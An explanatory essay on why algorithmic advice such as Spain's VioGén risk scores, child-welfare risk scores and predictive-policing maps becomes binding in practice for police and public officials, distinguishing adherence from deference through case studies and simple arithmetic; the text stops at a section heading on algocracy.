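# Why opaque algorithmic advice becomes binding in police forces and public agencies

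## Advice, discretion and rank: the background

Many staff in police forces and public agencies receive algorithmic advice, which is a score, forecast, match or recommendation that a computer system gives to an official who formally makes the decision. The official may reject the advice, but in some organisations almost nobody does. In an invented example, a duty officer takes a statement at two in the morning from a woman whose former partner has threatened her. The officer enters the answers to a questionnaire, and the system returns "low risk". The officer thinks this is wrong because the man has turned up outside the woman's new flat, at an address he was not supposed to have, and the questionnaire did not cover this. The form lets the officer raise the risk level and type a reason, but she leaves the level as it is, and the case goes into the morning's list as low risk.

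Advice is *formally binding* when a law, regulation or order obliges the official to follow it. No such rule applied here. The score was *binding in practice* because she followed it against her own judgement although she was free to reject it. She showed deference, which means following advice in a case where one would otherwise have decided differently. Deference is hard to see from outside because an officer who agreed with the score, or who was too busy to form a view, would also have left it unchanged, and the files would look the same. The adherence rate (the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice) therefore does not by itself measure deference.

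The invented case has a real counterpart. In Madrid in 2022, Lobna Hemid told police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions for VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. VioGén scored her case "low risk", the police accepted the score, and Hemid went home. Their acceptance doesn't show whether the officer thought the score was wrong, so this is certainly a case of adherence but only possibly one of deference.

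VioGén also combines discretion and obligation in one procedure. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas Foundation with figures up to 2021, describes the score as a recommendation that officers may raise. Eticas Foundation explains elsewhere that, under an instruction in force from March 2019, the system had five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", and each level triggered compulsory protection and monitoring measures, so an officer who left the score unchanged also triggered the measures attached to it. In 2025 Morondo Taramundi, a researcher at the University of Deusto, still described VioGén as a system in police use, but its status in 2026 is unconfirmed.

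Risk scores for people, such as VioGén's, are one of several kinds of system. Place forecasts pick out streets or blocks where crime is likely. *Machine justice* (Peeters and Schuilenburg, 2018) explains that some of these forecasts rely on the observation that burglaries cluster for a time after a first one, much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. Face matching compares an image, perhaps from a shop camera, with a stored collection and returns the people who most resemble it. Case flagging selects benefit claims, tax returns or child-protection referrals for a closer look. Language models produce text, such as a summary of a file or a draft decision letter. Their advice may be in the wording, with no score for the official to change.

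### Discretion at the front line

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official to choose between courses of action. The classic study of discretion in public services is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He called public workers "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as police officers, teachers, social workers and lower-court judges. He argued that their individual decisions together become the policy that an agency actually carries out, whatever its leadership has announced.

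Lipsky gives three reasons why managers do not simply remove this discretion. First, the situations are too complicated to write down in advance. A police officer cannot carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, the public wants officials to respond to each person with some compassion and flexibility, which a fixed format does badly. Third, discretion supports the workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States of the 1970s were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could hold only to the most basic of them. Statutes covered police conduct so densely that officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw, and had to choose.

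Discretion varies by task, and an officer handling gun-permit applications has little of it. But Lipsky found that staff who have discretion are very good at keeping it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to integrate its housing projects racially and to take assignment decisions away from its employees. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Many employees objected. They read the exceptions generously and coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, while project managers failed to report vacancies. The integration plan did not work. Doctors in the veterans' hospitals also seem to have worked around a rule, in their case a ban on treating outpatients, by listing patients as awaiting an admission that rarely came. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment, the number of patients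 listed as awaiting admission at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months.

These episodes make deference to a score puzzling, because staff who could weaken a binding rule in practice should find it easy to disregard advice that they may lawfully ignore. Lipsky's account of the work may explain part of this. Front-line staff have too many cases and too few resources, so they look for shortcuts, and management has supplied one in the score. They also attend most to policies backed by significant sanctions. The staff who resisted had advantages that the duty officer lacks. The Boston employees wanted to keep serving particular people and worked in an office where files often went missing. The officer has a doubt about one case, and her form records the score, the final level and the name of anyone who changed it, so a change is harder to hide.

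Installing an algorithmic tool does not make its advice binding, because officials can still reject the advice and some do. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) reports a 2017 study of criminal justice and web journalism by the sociologist Angèle Christin, in which managers praised the new systems while employees avoided them as far as they could and relied on their own judgement. Peeters and Schuilenburg draw on earlier work to argue that information technology turns street-level bureaucrats into "screen level" ones, who classify citizens where they once assessed them, and they conclude that human interference in the procedure disappears. That conclusion goes too far for algorithmic advice, where much depends on the organisation around the tool.

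### Office, rule and rank

The standard account of that organisation comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise it as an ideal type, a model against which to compare real administrations, with a rule-bound, impersonal and disciplined body of trained officials at its core. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, listed its features: each office has a fixed area of competence, higher offices supervise lower ones, and officials work from written files and apply general rules that they have had to learn.

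Two points in Weber's text matter for algorithmic advice. First, a higher office's right to supervise a lower one does not normally include the right to take over its work. The duty officer's sergeant may question and correct her, but the decision belongs to her post. Second, in Weber's account, a modern authority regulates matters by general rules rather than by a separate command for every case. A scoring formula fits this pattern closely because it applies the same calculation to everybody, and Peeters and Schuilenburg accordingly call algorithms the digital offspring of bureaucratic procedure. To the officer, however, the result looks like a judgment about one woman.

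Weber also explained why an official might think it right to act against her own judgement. In his 1919 lecture, available in English from Generation Online as *Politics as Vocation*, he said that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as conscientiously as if she agreed with it, even when it seems wrong to her, provided that she has objected and the superior insists. Without such discipline, he thought, the apparatus would fall apart. The duty officer's conduct resembles this but lacks the main safeguard. She followed a recommendation rather than a superior's order, so she had nobody to object to and nobody had to insist.

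Police forces apply rank more strictly than most public offices. A shift usually begins with a briefing, where a supervisor sets priorities and assigns tasks. A control room logs calls and movements, officers write up what they did, and outside inspectors may later read the records. Refusing a lawful order is normally itself a disciplinary matter, whereas a benefits caseworker who quarrels with a team leader more often risks a bad appraisal.

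Yet patrol work mostly takes place where no supervisor can see it. *Working the Street* (Brown, 1981) examined how bureaucratic controls affect patrol officers in the Los Angeles, Inglewood and Redondo Beach police departments in southern California. Lipsky observed that supervisors may even overlook some forbidden conduct because they need officers who will accept danger. So a force can leave its officers a great deal of freedom on the street and still control them tightly through paperwork. A risk score is on record as soon as the system produces it, whereas an officer's impression of the frightened woman at the desk is recorded only if the officer writes it down.

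### Accountability and its forums

A record matters because somebody may ask about it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and defend their conduct to the forum, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences as a result. Publishing information does not meet this definition by itself, because no particular forum has to examine it. Giving orders does not meet it either, because orders direct conduct in advance and accountability involves explaining it afterwards.

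Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, and he counted informal ones such as damage to a career. The forum does not have to impose them. He also noted that actors anticipate a bad judgement and adjust their behaviour. Accountability can therefore affect the duty officer even on a night when nobody questions her, because she can imagine having to explain to her sergeant why she changed the level.

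For a constable, the everyday forum is that sergeant, who answers to an inspector, who in turn answers to someone higher. Bovens called this hierarchical accountability, in which accounts pass along the chain of command and each middle manager is forum to those below and actor to those above. In its pure form, the rank and file never face outsiders, because the head of the organisation takes the blame in public. Police officers are only partly protected in this way. Bovens named them among the trained professionals who may also have to answer to disciplinary tribunals, which judge each person's own contribution. After a death, a constable may also have to explain the night's decision to a complaints investigator or a court.

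The benefits caseworker also answers first to a superior, usually a team leader, and perhaps to a colleague who checks a sample of decisions. Outside the agency, a claimant who loses money can appeal to a tribunal or complain to an ombudsman, and an audit office may examine error rates across thousands of claims. The agency usually responds as a whole in these proceedings, and the caseworker's name may never come up. Caseworkers are therefore held to account mostly inside the agency, and the team leader's questions are likely to matter more to them than what a judge might say a year later.

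Bovens pointed out that forums apply different standards, which he called the problem of many eyes. A court looks at legality, for example, while an auditor may look at cost. The official has to answer their questions, because the software cannot justify a score or be held to account for a bad one. Adensamer and colleagues write that staff usually keep final responsibility for the decision, even though they had no say in whether the organisation bought the system and must check its suggestions faster than before while only partly understanding it. They argue that responsibility requires the skills and knowledge to understand and question what the system does. By that standard, the duty officer's responsibility is doubtful, but she is still accountable because her superiors can call on her to explain the decision.

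### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when its users cannot tell how it reached its output. This can happen because the vendor or agency keeps the method secret, because nobody has taught staff to read the technical documentation, or because the model is too complex. A modern face-matching system or language model combines so many learned numerical values that even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular result in terms a person could check. Disclosing the method deals with secrecy and training staff deals with their lack of knowledge, but neither does much about complexity. For a complex model, the agency may have to switch to a simpler one or find a way to test results without following the calculation.

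People often associate opacity with advanced AI, but a very simple tool can be just as opaque to the person using it. VioGén is an example. San Martín Segura (2023) describes its police protocol as an actuarial algorithm, one that estimates risk from statistics on past cases, packaged as a software application. The audit by Eticas found a weighted sum. Each answer *x* counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, each question has a fixed weight *w*, and the program adds up the products:

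score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Anyone who had the weights could do this by hand. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who had worked on VioGén from its early stages, called the formula a "simple algorithm" in *Automating Society Report 2020*, a survey by the Berlin-based research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. He wrote that it gives more weight to the items that studies have tied more closely to repeat offending, but he declined to disclose the formula.

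An officer who sees a checklist's questions and the final risk level, but not the points, cannot tell which answers decided the level. Suppose a checklist has ten questions, five worth one point and five worth three, and the "medium" level begins at eight points. Five yes answers can then produce any odd total from 5 to 15, so the same number of warning signs may mean a low risk or one well above low. The officer in the invented case knows that no question covered the man's appearance at the new flat. Her doubt about the level may be sound, but she cannot check it against the calculation, because she does not know whether her answer about earlier harassment already carried a heavy weight. If it did, raising the level might count the same danger twice.

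The Basque police used a questionnaire for the same purpose, but its scoring was public. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector in the force, told AlgorithmWatch (*Basque Country*) that the 20 questions add up to at most 48 points, with one point for some answers and up to three for those that predict violence better. More than 24 points meant severe risk, more than 18 high and more than 10 medium. Whether the force still uses this version in 2026 is unconfirmed. An officer who knows these figures can see that a case is one point below a threshold, or that a missing answer might have changed the risk level. She can also identify the item behind her disagreement with the score, and a sergeant is likely to ask for at least that. Public weights do not make a tool accurate, and they do not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what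 it does not flag.

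## How often staff follow the advice, and what the rates can show

Accounts of VioGén repeatedly report that in about 95% of cases, Spanish police keep the risk level the system assigns. What this adherence rate means depends on what officers may do with the level, and the rules on this are lopsided.

### From questionnaire to protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, under a 2004 law on men's violence against their partners and former partners. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) describes it as a web application open to police, courts, prosecutors, prisons and social services. The two national forces, the Policía Nacional and the Guardia Civil, must use it, and local forces may join. The ministry presented a rebuilt platform, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The accompanying rules,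 *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), took effect on 30 June that year.

Under these rules, the officer handling the case fills in the form, never the victim. The officer should check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives and documents to leave as few answers as possible "not known". According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), one earlier version of the form had 39 items, covering the severity of past assaults, the man's behaviour (jealousy, drug use, unemployment), the woman's vulnerability and aggravating circumstances. The program adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a risk level. A version introduced in March 2019 also ran a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimated the danger of a lethal attack and could raise the risk level automatically.

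The 2025 instruction states that the system does not use machine learning and that the cut-offs between levels stay fixed as it runs. Eticas Foundation had alleged that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the state can afford. Fixed cut-offs don't disprove this, because budgets may have influenced where the designers put them.

The four levels are now low, medium, high and extreme. The instruction abolished a fifth, "not appreciated", partly because some women at that level went on to suffer serious attacks and the label no longer made sense. Officers must immediately apply the police measures set for each level, and they may add others. The Star reported that, under the earlier protocols, low scores mainly led to follow-up calls, higher scores to police patrols and tracking of the man's movements, and extreme scores to 24-hour surveillance. The level also determines when police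 must review the case. If nothing new happens, the deadline is 72 hours for an extreme case, seven days for a high one and 30 days for a medium one. For a low one, it is 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 if they are not.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

The Ministerio del Interior lets officers raise the level at the end of each assessment, including periodic reassessments, if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect and think a higher level is necessary to protect the woman. No rule on levels lets an officer lower one. A more general passage says that officers can "modify" the result and make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, but it ties that decision to the protocol's rules, which mention only increases. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas Foundation, writing about earlier versions, also describe only increases.

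An officer who thinks the level is too high may still be able to lower it by changing an answer on the initial form. Police may complete that form as often as necessary until they send their report to the court, within a limit of 72 hours. The file would then show full agreement with the result, because the officer had changed the input instead of overriding the level. No published figures show how often this happens, if it happens at all.

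VioGén's advice is therefore formally binding on officers who want a lower risk level, because they can only raise it. This affects the adherence rate regardless of officers' psychology. Officers who would have preferred a lower level count as adhering because they had no choice, and so do all officers whose cases are rated extreme, because no higher level exists.

Raising a level also creates work beyond any written reasons the officer has to give. The measures are compulsory, so a higher level commits the unit to patrols or monitoring it may not have the staff for. A police union told The Star that in some places one officer was assigned more than 100 victims, and a Guardia Civil commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrived every day. An officer may leave a low score unchanged because the unit is short-staffed, despite thinking the woman is in more danger than the score indicates.

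### Where the 95% comes from

AlgorithmWatch reports that officers kept the automatic outcome in 95% of cases, a figure it attributes to a 2014 study that it does not name. Eticas Foundation then gave the same percentage in its outside audit. In June 2022, The Markup cited Eticas for the figure in *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* and warned that the audit had relied on limited data. In 2024, officials told reporters that police accept the scores about 95% of the time.

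The same figure appears several times, but these appearances should not be counted as separate measurements. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old one. If the figure goes back to 2014, it predates the new protocols of 2016, 2019 and 2025. The 2019 protocol added the H-scale to the calculation, and the 2025 protocol cut the five levels to four. No adherence rate specific to VioGén 2 has appeared. The 95% figure is best read as evidence that overrides were rare in the 2010s and that officials in 2024 still thought they were rare.

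The ministry has not told its officers to obey the score. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual from the ministry's own studies office, presents the result as a probabilistic estimate meant to help the professional decide. Eticas nevertheless concluded from the 95% figure that the system, in effect, chooses the protection each woman receives. That conclusion holds only if officers would have decided differently without the score in a good share of those cases, and the percentage doesn't show whether they would have.

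### Fifty-five of 98

The Star reported an analysis of Spanish judicial reports published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports included the VioGén risk scores of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed. Of these women, 55 had scored negligible (the old "not appreciated" level) or low. AlgorithmWatch cites a leaked judicial document from 2014 that covers 15 women killed that year who had previously reported their aggressor. Fourteen of them had been at one of the two lowest levels.

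These numbers justify an inquiry into each case, but they cannot measure accuracy because they include only women who were killed. Measuring accuracy would also require the number of women at each level who were not killed. In 2024, about 83% of the 92,000 active cases were at the lower levels. If that share held throughout the period, the lower levels contained 83% of the women and 56% of the deaths, while the higher levels contained 17% of the women and 44% of the deaths. A woman at a higher level would then have been nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman at a lower one. This calculation is rough because it combines deaths over a dozen years with a count of active cases from 2024. But it shows that a score can separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones even when most victims come from the large low-risk group.

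Protection also complicates the comparison, because women with high scores received patrols and surveillance that may have saved some of their lives. If so, their survival makes the high scores look like false alarms and leaves low-scored women as a larger share of the dead. The ministry also objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in some the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed.

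A fairer test is whether the score predicts repeat violence in general, which is what it was built to do. López Ossorio and his team, who work on the system for the ministry, published such a test in 2017 and found an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which violence recurred had a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. So VioGén ranked cases clearly better than chance but still made many mistakes. In ministry figures from 2024, about 8% of the women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, so an officer could reasonably doubt a low score.

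The error figures show that officers had reason to use their power to raise a risk level, and that failing to use it could have very serious consequences. Neither the deaths nor the AUC shows that officers deferred to the algorithm.

### The ministry's defence and the next protocol

The ministry told reporters in 2024 that the government had been the "first to carry out self-criticism" when mistakes occurred. It pointed out that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 had been killed after an assessment, and argued that such rare events are hard to predict. It also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of gender-violence cases to about 15%, and called VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact".

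The argument about rarity is sound, but the claim about the fall is weaker. The police, the courts and the law all changed over the same years, and there is no comparable group of Spanish women whom police protected without the score. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told The Markup that nobody really knows whether giving police such tools improves their response. He also criticized the evidence on VioGén, which comes largely from researchers who work on the system with the government.

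The system remains in use. The Ministerio del Interior's monthly statistics for May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), describe the four levels of the 2025 protocol and the compulsory measures for each. In January 2026, *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (El País, 2026) reported more than eight million assessments since 2007 and over 100,000 active cases. The officials in charge told the newspaper that they were preparing a thorough revision of the questions. They expected to add digital violence, attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the couple's children, and to drop indicators that were no longer statistically important. In December, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry, by then part of a caretaker government, was still preparing a new protocol, which the next government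 would have to put into effect.

Better questions could lower the number of wrong scores. The adherence rate could then rise because officers had less to object to, not because they had become more submissive.

### Adherence is not deference

Polish job centre staff followed the advice even more often than the Spanish police. From 2014 until Poland abolished the scheme in 2019, they used a computerised questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but reportedly did so in under 1% of cases. This could mean that the clerks had stopped deciding for themselves, that they rarely cared which profile a person got, or that the questionnaire mostly produced the profile they would have picked.

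Simple arithmetic separates these readings. Call the share of cases in which the official would have reached the same result without the advice *prior agreement*. Suppose that nobody who agreed at first then overrides. All the agreed cases then end in adherence, and whatever adherence is left over must come from officials who disagreed and gave way. Dividing that remainder by the total share of disagreements gives the deference rate:

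deference = (adherence − prior agreement) / (1 − prior agreement)

Two organisations can have the same adherence rate even if their staff defer to the advice at very different rates. For example, officials in each might follow the advice in 950 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 95%. In the first organisation, officials would have made the same decision without the advice in 700 cases. They disagreed at first in the other 300 and gave way in 250 of those, or 83%. In the second, officials already agreed with the advice in 950 cases and overrode it in the other 50, so they never deferred.

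| Prior agreement | Deference at 95% adherence | Deference at 99% adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 70% | 83% | 97% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 80% |

The left-hand results fall slowly at first and then very fast. Between 90% and 95% prior agreement, deference drops from half of all disagreements to none, so even a careful estimate of prior agreement could leave the level of deference very uncertain. The results also depend on the assumption that officials never override advice they at first agreed with. If officials in the 70% example overrode 2% of those cases, perhaps because new information came in, then deference was 88% rather than 83%.

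Nobody has published a figure for prior agreement in VioGén, but there are reasons to think it was substantial. The officer supplies the answers, so the score already reflects much of what worries her. Some agreement would also occur by chance, because most cases fall at the lower levels. If an officer never saw the scores and picked 83% of cases at random for the lower levels, the same share as the system, the two would still agree on whether a case belonged at a lower or higher level 72% of the time (0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17). A real officer who listens to the woman should agree with the system more often than that. Agreement on the exact level would be lower, however, and on these grounds alone the Spanish figure is compatible with either widespread deference or rather little.

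The rate needs a further correction because VioGén lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose that in 100 of the 300 disagreements above, the officer wanted a lower level. Those cases cannot be used to measure her willingness to dissent, because she had no way to act on her view. In the other 200 she could raise the level and did so 50 times, so she deferred in 75% of the disagreements where she had a choice.

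Even a correct deference rate would combine officials who look at the file again after seeing the score and change their minds with officials who still think the score is wrong but follow it anyway. The advice is binding in practice only for the second group. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher needs some record of what each official thought before and after seeing the score.

### Evidence on what staff would otherwise have done

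De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff at a US child-maltreatment hotline, who see a risk score when deciding which calls to investigate. Chouldechova (2022), a member of the team, explains that a software glitch sometimes made the tool show a misestimated score. The error affected the score but not the family's situation. Staff who simply obeyed the tool would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones, but the hotline's staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Their decisions had still moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, so the scores had some influence.

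A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it was accurate about the child. Staff followed faulty scores less often, but they may still have followed some against their first impression. The study does show that staff had not stopped judging the calls for themselves. Whether the hotline still used the tool in 2026 is unconfirmed.

A randomised trial shows a score's influence more directly, because access to the score is random. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell. Some supervisors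 must therefore have decided differently because of the score, and the outcomes suggest that many of those changes helped the children. An average effect does not show how many supervisors were persuaded by the score and how many merely complied with it.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chose which to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports. The county randomly assigned teams to see or not see a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from 460 pieces of administrative data. The score predicted the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

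This study is unusually informative because caseworkers read and discussed the family's history and the new report, and reached a first assessment, before they opened the score. Any change of mind would therefore be audible in the recording. Eiermann and colleagues found only two changes in response to a high score. In one, the team had planned to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, a team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable with that, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Both teams appear to have been persuaded to take a second look, rather than resigned to a score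 they disbelieved.

Otherwise the caseworkers mostly treated the score as a comment on a decision they had already made. If it matched, they said so and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Caseworkers found mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted them, they explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past, or that it lacked current information, such as whether a parent was already seeing a counsellor. One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because the old concerns had already been investigated. This pattern is close to selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. But some of the objections were well founded, since the model had no access to the new report the caseworkers had just read.

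There was no statistically significant association between the scores and the decisions. That result alone is weak evidence about deference, because a sample of this size could miss a modest effect, and an association can arise without deference when staff and software react to the same facts. The recorded conversations are stronger evidence, but the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch the recordings, the tool was new to them, and only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score. The county has since updated the tool, and its use in 2026 is unconfirmed.

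The findings also don't transfer easily to a Spanish police station at night. The Colorado caseworkers formed a view before they saw the number, had colleagues in the room to agree with, and had learned in training that no score obliged them to do anything. A VioGén officer sees the level as soon as she completes the form, often has nobody to consult, and must apply the measures that come with it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told The Star that people should state their own decision before they see the system's. If VioGén officers did this, the ministry could use its own files to calculate how often they already agreed with the system, though an officer who has just written down "high" may also find it easier to stand by that rating.

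In one of the Colorado meetings, the team decided to take no action, then worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision on review "because of the score". The score mattered here for a reason unrelated to any information it might provide about the child.

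## How a chain of command turns a forecast into an order

The Colorado caseworkers who worried about their supervisor still had a decision to make, but a patrol officer with a crime forecast often doesn't, because a supervisor has already turned the forecast into an assignment. A commander can treat a map of likely burglaries as advice and ignore it. Once the commander tells an officer to spend part of the shift in one of the marked squares, however, the officer has an order. The forecast can therefore become formally binding on the officer, although no rule requires anyone to follow the computer.

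### From a probability to a patrol car

*Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) describes predictive policing as a chain that runs from crime data through analysis and the distribution of maps to street patrols, whose work changes the data for the next round. The book draws on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland and pays particular attention to how each unit turns its results into something the next can use.

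At the head of the chain is a probability. The Dutch police built their own forecasting program, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), and introduced it in 2013. It divides a city into squares of 125 by 125 metres and the day into four-hour blocks. For each square and block, it estimates the chance of a crime such as burglary by logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

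Here *z* is a weighted sum of about 50 facts about the square, such as past crimes in and around it, and the formula converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, an ordinary square might have *z* = −7.6, which gives about 0.05%, or one burglary in 2,000 four-hour blocks. A square with *z* = −5.3 comes out at about 0.5%, or one in 200. That is ten times the risk, but a patrol there will still almost always find nothing. If the map shows the second square in red, readers can see that the risk is raised but not that it is still tiny. Usually only the people who run the model see the probability, so only they can object that it is too small to justify a patrol.

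An analyst then decides which forecasts to pass on. Egbert and Leese describe a Monday morning in a Swiss police station in 2016, when an officer loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that estimates where burglars may strike again within 72 hours. He reasonably rejected one alert because the burglary seemed to stem from relationship troubles and not to be the work of professionals. He confirmed the others and sent central planning a short memo on each, with a coloured map and recommended measures. A planner who receives only the confirmed alerts cannot tell a clear case from one the officer nearly rejected. The planner can still object that patrols have more urgent work, but has little basis for questioning the forecast.

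At the briefing, a sergeant may have half a minute for the forecast square, enough to give the place, the hours and the type of crime. Officers who know the street can still object at this point, in front of colleagues who may know it too. Once the sergeant has assigned someone to the square, objecting to the forecast means complaining about an order.

An experiment in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016 separated these two stages. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) explains that in five "awareness" districts, officers heard about the predicted squares at roll call and were asked to concentrate on them when able. In ten other districts, officers heard the same, but supervisors also had to dedicate a car to the squares, and its crew did not have to answer radio calls from elsewhere. Officers in the awareness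 districts could therefore weigh the forecast against their other work, while someone else had already made that judgment for the crews of the dedicated cars.

Officers on patrol keep some discretion over how they carry out the order. They can walk the square and talk to shopkeepers, or drive through it once. An officer who thinks the forecast is wrong can tell the sergeant over the radio or quietly spend the time elsewhere.

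Location data make it riskier for officers to quietly ignore a forecast, but only if someone checks the data for a particular car. Gerstner (2023) used GPS data to study a German pilot of PRECOBS that ran from August 2017 to June 2018. After the 273 alerts the police accepted, they spent roughly 100 to 125% more time within 500 metres of the burglary, usually over seven days. Police presence also rose after burglaries without an alert, but by less, so the forecast accounts for only part of the increase. The GPS data were anonymous, so they could show whether the force as a whole responded but not which officer had stayed away. It is unconfirmed whether the German and Swiss forces in these accounts still used PRECOBS in 2026.

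A supervisor who can identify the car can check whether the officer went to the square, but will learn little about whether the forecast was right. If nothing happened there, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, the forecast may have been wrong, or the square may have had one of the 199 quiet blocks out of 200. The log could therefore be strong evidence that an officer disobeyed, but it would give almost no support to an officer who says the square was a waste of time.

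### Cage and colleague

Police forces differ in how they run this chain. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared Berlin and Amsterdam to find out whether differences in use come from the technology or from the organisation around it. They chose these two forces because they had comparable forecasting systems but different organisational settings. According to Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French-language summary of the study, they interviewed people at several levels of each force, read policy documents, and coded the interviews for what people could do with the system, what they thought they should do with it, and what they knew or assumed about it.

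Berlin's system, KrimPro, divided the city into 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 metres and calculated a burglary risk for each one every day. A square that reached "high risk" kept that label for three days, so an officer might patrol a square whose score had since fallen. Local units received coloured risk maps as PDF files. Their staff had no training in the system and regarded it as a black box. They generally accepted it as a valid source of information, but disagreed about whether it made police work more efficient. Interviewees reported strong pressure to follow its advice, and the force monitored compliance.

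In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists consulted CAS for their daily briefings and weekly advisory reports, so most of the force never saw it. The specialists could choose which types of crime the map displayed, and the force expected them to add their own knowledge to the result. Most interviewees thought the system could help them, though a minority of the specialists saw no added value in it. The force also insisted that staff use CAS and tracked its use, but did not enforce compliance as Berlin did.

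Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the system reinforces existing hierarchical control, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague", which leaves room for professional judgement. They attribute the difference to administrative culture, the dominant norms and interpretations in each force. The Berlin police saw a rational organisation supported by algorithms as legitimate. In Amsterdam, legitimacy depended on how well police professionals did their work, and a good tool could help them do it better.

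If the two systems really were alike, these two cases are enough to refute the idea that technology alone determines how binding its advice becomes. But they don't show that culture made the difference, because other things differed too. Berlin's local units received a finished PDF and no training, while Amsterdam's specialists could adjust the map and had built up expertise by working with it. Even if these differences reflect administrative culture, a force could train its staff without changing its culture, and that alone might change how binding the advice is.

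The two patterns may also come from different points in the chain of command. In Berlin, the local units that received the maps were under pressure, while in Amsterdam, the specialists who decided what to pass on had discretion. An analyst probably has more discretion than a local unit in almost any police force. It would be fairer to compare Berlin's analysts with Amsterdam's, and patrol officers in one city with those in the other.

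Local police units in Berlin felt strong pressure to act on forecasts that had no proven effect on crime and that the city's officials presented modestly. For *Beyond Effectiveness*, Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020) interviewed representatives of the analytic branches of three German state police forces, including Berlin's, who did not claim that their programs directly reduced crime. Before Berlin acquired any forecasting software, the city's government described such programs as an aid to deployment whose success depended on having enough staff, in an answer reproduced in kleineAnfragen's *Kriminalitätsentwicklung Einbruchsdelikte in Berlin*.

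In an answer with figures up to 2025, Berlin's city government told the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, that targeted operations against burglary are based on daily situation reports and tips from the public. It is unconfirmed whether KrimPro contributed to these reports in 2026, or whether CAS was used in the Netherlands that year.

### Algocracy

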